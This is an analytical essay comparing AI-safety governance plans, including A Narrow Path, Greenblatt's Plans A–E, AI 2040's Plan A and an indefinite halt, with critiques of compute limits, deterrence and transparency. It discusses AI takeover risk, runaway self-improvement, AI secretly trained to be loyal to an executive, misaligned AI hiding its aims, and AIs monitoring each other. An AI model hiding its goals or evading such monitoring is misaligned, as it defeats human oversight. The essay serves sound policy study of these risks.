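The group applied the test to the idea that the leading American company should use part of its lead to work on safety. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the resulting story, in which a president promises strong regulation and negotiates with China for a year. The talks fail because China insists on checking compliance itself and the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. The leading company pauses just before it can fully automate its research. Competitors catch up, the companies tell the president that they can devote 20% of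 their compute to safety and still stay ahead of China, and the race resumes. Someone who had written only "the leader should slow down" might have missed the problem of inspections.

The test is better at exposing bad plans than at confirming good ones, since a skilled writer can make an unlikely chain of events sound plausible. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group gave a higher probability, even though adding an event to a story cannot make it more likely.

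Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, similarly thinks that scenarios lock in assumptions and look more coherent than they are. He would rather muddle through. Mowshowitz replies in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that even people who muddle through need to work out their next options. The AI Futures Project makes the same point by quoting President Eisenhower's remark that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything."

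### *A Narrow Path*

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024 because it had found no other plan that tried to deal with the whole problem. ControlAI assumes that AI could cause extinction and asks how countries could cooperate to prevent this for at least 20 years.

The plan has three phases. In the first, called Safety, countries immediately pass laws that prevent anyone from developing AI that people can't control. In the second, Stability, they set up international institutions so that those laws survive rivalry between states and attempts by rogue developers to evade them. In the third, Flourishing, researchers develop a science of measuring intelligence and ways to design AI that is safe from the start, so that they can then build more powerful AI that people control.

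*Critique of The Narrow Path* (starship006, 2024) lists four conditions for the Safety phase: no AI that improves other AI, can break out of its environment, lacks known bounds on its abilities, or has superhuman general intelligence. National regulators would license large training runs and could shut down a project or, in extreme cases, dissolve the company.

The critic objects that these conditions are burdensome and that the laws they require would be unpopular. This objection is stronger now than in 2024. AI writes most of the leading companies' code, so a ban on AI that improves AI would force them to abandon the way they work. ControlAI could answer that the ban would have been much less disruptive at the time ControlAI proposed it.

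Twenty years is also a long time to enforce a limit on compute. *A Narrow Path* would ban training above 10<sup>27</sup> operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, regulators would have to lower that limit about 59,000-fold over ten years to keep the strongest legal model equally capable. A single H100 chip could then reach the lowered limit in about a year. A ban on automated research would slow the improvement in algorithms, but the plan needs that improvement to slow a great deal.

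ControlAI also wants regulators to be independent of politicians, which would be hard to achieve in China's one-party state. In the 2010s some Chinese local governments under-reported pollution to protect their industries, until the central government sent its own inspectors. A similar arrangement might work for AI, in which the central government backs the inspectors and inspectors from other countries check their work.

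### Plans for different amounts of political will

ControlAI describes what governments would have to do. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) instead describes what people should do with whatever political will exists. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control misaligned AI.

His Plan A requires strong international cooperation and provides about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled increase in AI's abilities. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company is two to nine months ahead and uses that time for safety. In Plan D, company leaders barely support the effort, and a small internal team with limited compute tries to get as much safety research as it can out of AI before handing work over to it. In Plan E, almost nobody is trying, so the priority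 is to build political will.

Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The technical problem is the same in both, so he thinks most of the danger depends on how much time and effort people put into solving it.

He nonetheless recommends concentrating on Plans C and D. An invented example shows how this can make sense. If a campaign raises the chance of Plan A by one percentage point at the expense of Plan E, the total risk falls by 0.68 points. If Plan D has a 40% chance of happening and a company's safety team can cut the risk under that plan by 5 points, the total risk falls by 2 points, so the team does more good even though Plan D is much worse than Plan A. However, company leaders may see a safety team managing with very few resources and conclude that it needs no more.

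### AI 2040: Plan A

Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released on 9 July 2026. Thomas Larsen led the six-person team, which also included the forecaster Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the group. The group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended either in extinction or in a few people gaining permanent power. The new scenario is mainly a recommendation. The group predicts what would happen if governments adopted Plan A but doesn't expect them to. It calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of".

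In the story, AI is the main issue of the 2028 US election. In 2029 the president proposes a deal to end the race, and China accepts, partly because it fears what the United States would do if it built superintelligence first. Both sides declare their chips, admit inspectors and stop all new training, while existing models keep serving customers. By the end of the year most countries have joined a body called the Consortium. Training resumes in 2030 under four principles:

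1. Buy time. Developers slow down whenever they can't show with high confidence that the next step is safe.
2. Make research fully transparent. Companies publish how they train their models and what their research computers are doing, but customers' conversations stay private.
3. Spread AI widely. Because research is public and progress is slow, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
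4. Keep progress reversible. Governments steer developers towards using more chips instead of better algorithms, since people can switch off a data centre but can't take back an idea.

*Total research transparency would be nice* describes the second principle as the plan's main mechanism. If everyone can see how a company trains its AI, competitors and outside experts can object to a dangerous experiment. They may also notice if the company is secretly training its AI to be loyal to its chief executive.

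The fourth principle addresses a danger that the deal creates. If the world keeps making chips for years and the deal then collapses, the race will resume with ten or a hundred times as much compute. The plan therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. According to Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, each side's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep running. If one side cheated, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that building in third countries should let either side destroy them without bloodshed or a world war.

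Each country also keeps chips in storage, in roughly the same proportions as before the deal: 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. If the deal collapses, the balance of chips should therefore be about what it was before.

By 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops making it more capable. In an interview introduced by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says he wants to get that far before pausing because he doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment even in a decade. He thinks a billion trustworthy AIs, each as good as a human researcher and thinking 100 times as fast, could plausibly do it in a few years. During the pause, AIs with different origins watch one another, and testers constantly try to defeat the safeguards.

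Under the plan, the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. In the story, researchers solve alignment, and regulators begin to relax the limits in 2040. People then hand over so much to AI that they could no longer shut it all down. The plan ends in a deliberate handover, as the group's alignment roadmap does, but after ten years of work instead of a few months.

Life would still change very fast during this slowdown. Hamamoto reports that in the scenario the US economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and that by 2035 AI and robots do about 85% of all work, measured by its value. A dividend funded by permit fees pays every American adult $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. People in other countries receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. The group calls this difference a concession to political reality.

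James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, considers 50% growth in one year close to fantasy. Mowshowitz also finds the economic forecasts optimistic, but thinks the policies would make sense with much slower growth. That is true of the chip controls and the pause, but slower growth could weaken public support, since voters who lost their jobs and received a small dividend might turn against the government that made the deal.

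### What the estimates can support

Lifland compares the main options in a supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*. Hamamoto reports his estimates, which assume the United States starts each plan in early 2029. The last column gives the range of odds from five of the scenario's six writers.

| Plan | What happens | From automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that the plan happens |
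| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A verified international slowdown with public research | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The United States sabotages Chinese AI and uses the extra lead for safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | US regulation slows development by at least two months | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company slows down by at least a month on its own | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
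| D | Companies race, with at least 1% of their resources going to safety | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The plan letters mostly follow Greenblatt's, but Plan B now involves sabotage. The group thinks Plan B might gain more time than Plan C but fears that it could lead to war, or that a government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown. All five writers who gave odds consider Plan D the most likely.

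If these estimates are right, shifting ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the overall chance of avoiding takeover by 4.7 points. But avoiding takeover is far from enough for a great future. Even under Plan A, the estimates imply a 30% chance (72% minus 42%) that people keep AI from taking over but the future still isn't great, for example because a dictator controls obedient AI.

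Lifland says he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D, but "very much not confident" in the exact figures. He estimates that safety researchers would put in a total of a million years of work under Plan A, compared with 200 under Plan D, and have 200,000 times as much compute. He thinks this would roughly triple the chance of avoiding takeover, but he has no experimental evidence for that figure. The extra research could barely change the chance or make success nearly certain, because nobody knows how much research alignment needs.

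His colleagues' estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover also vary, from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt) under Plan D, but only from 70% to 81% under Plan A. Switching from D to A therefore raises the chance by at least 60 percentage points in Kokotajlo's estimate and by at most 26 in Greenblatt's. They agree that A is better despite disagreeing about how dangerous a race would be, which is some support for the ranking. But they worked on the plan together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts would be.

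The plan may also look better in the comparison because of the circumstances in which governments would adopt it. A world where the US and China can agree on inspections probably has calmer and more competent governments than one where they can't, and such governments would handle AI better under any plan.

The group has a respectable record of predicting AI progress. In February 2026 it found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. The best score on one coding test in mid-2025 was 74.5% instead of the predicted 85%, while METR's time horizons almost exactly matched the forecast. This record is a reason to take the group's technology forecasts seriously, but it is weak evidence of whether a treaty would hold or how well regulators would judge a safety case.

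Estimates of the odds that governments will try Plan A also vary. The summary by Rodriguez and Cox gives 5–20% instead of 3–15%, and Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate. He puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A goes ahead.

### Plan S and the case for stopping altogether

The scenario also includes Plan S, an indefinite halt. A new US president declares that nobody should "build god", and China agrees to a moratorium. Governments track the chips, stop large training runs and ban research into better algorithms. Existing models stay in use, and customers get about twice as much access because the chips once used for training now run those models. AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress slows at least tenfold. MIRI's treaty draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*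 (2025), sets out detailed rules for such a halt.

The AI Futures Project says Plan S might be better than Plan A, but it prefers Plan A, mainly because it expects any deal to weaken eventually. Lifland estimates a 35–40% chance that an international deal ends or loses much of its effect within five years. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the chance would be 58–64% over ten years, so the deal would probably fail or weaken badly before 2040. Under Plan A, researchers would have learned a great deal by then from studying and using more capable AI. Under Plan S, they would return to the race with much less progress on safety.

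Secret projects may also be more dangerous during a halt. Under Plan A, a hidden laboratory has to overtake open projects that have far more chips. If those projects stop advancing, as they do under Plan S, even slow secret progress could eventually put the laboratory ahead.

Supporters of a halt answer that Plan A requires too much good judgement. Its regulators must repeatedly decide, for dozens of companies, whether the next step is safe, while the companies and the public want to continue. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that in the failures the group itself describes, the monitoring works but people ignore it. For example, regulators defer to companies, or officials approve a weak safety case because they want the project to succeed.

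Nate Soares of MIRI further objects that people who work on alignment with AI's help are likely to settle on wrong answers and press ahead instead of concluding that present methods are hopeless. He still calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, and thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

The choice between Plan A and Plan S depends on how long a deal would last and how much expert-level AI would help with alignment. If a deal could last for decades, Lifland thinks Plan S might be at least as good as Plan A. If the deal would probably fail within a few years, Plan S would achieve little in that time unless human researchers make progress without stronger models. Both plans start with the same chip tracking and training pause, so governments could begin before choosing between them.

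### More compute waiting if the deal fails

Forethought's main criticism is that Plan A builds up "dry tinder", meaning compute and algorithms that would speed up runaway AI self-improvement if the deal collapsed. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make self-improvement about five times as fast. A process that would have taken a year without the deal would therefore take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040 (about 600 times as fast). A country that broke the deal could also immediately use every published algorithm that the Consortium had banned as too dangerous.

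How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If a race today is 99% likely to cause extinction, a faster race can't add much risk. But if the risk today is 10% because a shortage of compute would prevent runaway self-improvement, Plan A could create a danger that didn't exist before.

Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat to destroy compute, which is supposed to prevent such a race. Nuclear deterrence works by making each side afraid to attack, but Plan A needs a country that detects cheating to attack at once, knowing that it will lose its own data centres in return. Most of both sides' automated industry would also have to be destroyed, because factories and robots could quickly replace the data centres. A president might hesitate for days, and by 2040 even a delay of a few hours could be too long.

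The threat is even harder to arrange with more than two powers. If Europe placed some of its data centres within American reach and some within Chinese reach, the United States couldn't stop a European breach without China's help. China and Europe could also break the deal together.

As one fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a breach. This would remove the hesitation but also the chance for a person to recognise a false alarm, and few governments are likely to accept that.

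Forethought's alternative is to stop building chips and factories and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. That would leave much less compute available if the deal failed. The main drawback is that progress through more chips is probably safer, because developers can use large models that write out their reasoning in words. Better algorithms may lead to smaller models whose reasoning people can't read. Algorithms also leak to secret projects more easily than chips do.

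Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but it would start with algorithms because governments could reverse that choice later by building more data centres, whereas almost nobody would agree to demolish existing ones. This argument is strong for chips but incomplete, because nobody can erase an algorithm either. Forethought still supports the basic idea of Plan A and thinks its concerns might not outweigh the benefits.

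### Would governments agree to it?

The plan's writers doubt that governments will adopt it, and critics have found some of its steps even harder to believe. One doubted that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres in Canada, which China chose because the United States could easily strike there. The scenario doesn't include nationalising the AI companies, but a reader of the launch post thought that a government frightened enough to make this deal would do that first, and that it could be easier to promise in an election.

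Mowshowitz replies that politics can change suddenly. In January 2020 hardly anyone would have predicted lockdowns lasting months or trillions of dollars in emergency payments. Kokotajlo cites the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose officials coordinated constantly while Soviet spies stole atomic secrets. Both examples show that governments can do what once looked impossible, but in both cases the emergency was visible to everyone, whereas misaligned AI might hide its aims until people could no longer respond.

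Others reject the plan because they don't expect superintelligence. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario implausible, and Mowshowitz agrees that someone with that view should oppose Plan A. Buterin is unsure who is right and suggests that the two sides agree on triggers, such as unemployment above 25% or an exceptionally bad pandemic. If enough of them occurred within a set time, sceptics would become more open to a slowdown. Sceptics could accept this because they expect that the triggers will never occur. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make the agreement and who would keep it, since people have already ignored many supposed red lines. A law that took effect automatically would be harder to ignore than a promise, though a legislature could still repeal it.

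The AI Futures Project has also proposed smaller first steps. In August it suggested that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and research. One option is to let developers automate research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September that the leading companies spend about half their compute on AI research, and that cutting this to about 10% would slow the race considerably. The freed chips could serve customers or safety researchers. Congress could impose such limits without Chinese consent or data centres in Mongolia, but they would gain less time than Plan A.

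### Publishing all the research

Total transparency conflicts with reversibility. Governments can destroy data centres if the deal fails, but every rival will still have the published algorithms. A secret project could also use them to help make up for its shortage of chips, and criminals might use a new technique to make an old downloadable model more dangerous.

The group answers that companies will look for fewer breakthroughs if they can't keep them secret and profit from them. It adds that the Consortium would encourage progress that depends on huge amounts of compute, which is of little use to someone with a few hidden chips. The first answer is doubtful, because Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and academics compete to make discoveries that they publish openly. The second is more convincing, though nobody can be sure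 that the next important idea will need a large data centre.

But transparency also has large benefits. It lets many more researchers study alignment on the strongest models, and it replaces trust in a few companies with evidence that outsiders can check. A compromise would be to publish each model's goals, test results and safety methods but show the most powerful training techniques only to inspectors. This would weaken the second and third principles, because outsiders would have less evidence and small companies would find it harder to catch up.

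### Dictators and the balance of power

Plan A would bring China much closer to the United States in AI. By 2040 the United States would have 35% of the compute within the deal and China 20%, and both would have the same algorithms. Forethought fears that if the deal failed and neither side destroyed the data centres, China's industrial strength could help it win the race. A victory for its government could lead to a single global dictator. If both sides destroyed them, China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth, though China would keep what it had learned.

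Forethought still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover much more than it raises the risk of dictatorship. Plan D could also lead to dictatorship, because an American president or chief executive could end up controlling the only superintelligence.

Krier worries that governments everywhere would gain power in the name of transparency. The group replies that it doesn't propose nationalising AI companies, and that the US government already has strong powers over them. Public research would make those powers easier to watch. Each country would also regulate its own companies, so there would be no single world regulator to capture.

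These answers work better against a world dictatorship than against the dictatorships that already exist. Spreading expert-level AI widely gives it to authoritarian governments too. Public research would reveal that a ruler had trained his AI to obey him, but it wouldn't stop him. The deal could even protect him if other countries overlooked his repression to keep his cooperation. Lifland's estimates allow for such outcomes, but the plan protects against them much less than it protects against misalignment.

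### Six questions for each plan

Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that people could use Plan A as a minimum standard for judging what politicians propose. *Additional research for Plan A*, the group's list of work it would like others to do, notes that nobody has yet publicly worked through a rival proposal in nearly as much detail. The table compares how the plans in this section answer the six questions that a roadmap must address. It omits Plans B, C and D, which the group wrote as alternatives to avoid.

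| Question | *A Narrow Path* | Greenblatt's plans | AI 2040's Plan A | Plan S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What end state? | Powerful AI under human control, after at least 20 years without superintelligence | AI trustworthy enough to take over safety work | Aligned superintelligence from 2040, with power widely spread | No stronger AI until it is safe, perhaps for decades |
| What trigger? | None, since countries should start immediately | How much political will and lead time exist | A US–China deal to start, expert-level AI to pause, and high confidence in alignment to resume | A US–China deal to start, with no fixed test for resuming |
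| What action? | Ban dangerous kinds of AI and license large training runs | Spend the available time on safety | Slow down, publish research and track chips | Stop large training runs and ban research into better algorithms |
| Who decides? | National regulators, later with international oversight | Governments in Plans A and B, companies in C and D | The Consortium sets common rules, and each country regulates its own companies | Governments that join the moratorium |
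| How do others check? | Licensing and international oversight | It depends on the plan, with outside checks most likely under A | Inspections, chip tracking and public research | Inspections and chip tracking |
| What if a step fails? | Regulators can close projects, and international institutions try to hold states to the deal | People fall back on the next plan down | Countries destroy the new data centres, or extend the pause if alignment is unsolved | The race may resume with little progress on safety |

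Plan A has the most complete answers, but its weakest is on what would start the process. It specifies what should happen once the two governments agree, but gives much less detail on what would lead them to negotiate. In its scenario, that takes an election about AI and a president willing to propose the deal. If the proposal came only once AI could automate coding, the governments would have about a year before AI could take over, by Lifland's estimate for Plan D. The first declarations and inspections alone take most of a year in Plan A's scenario.
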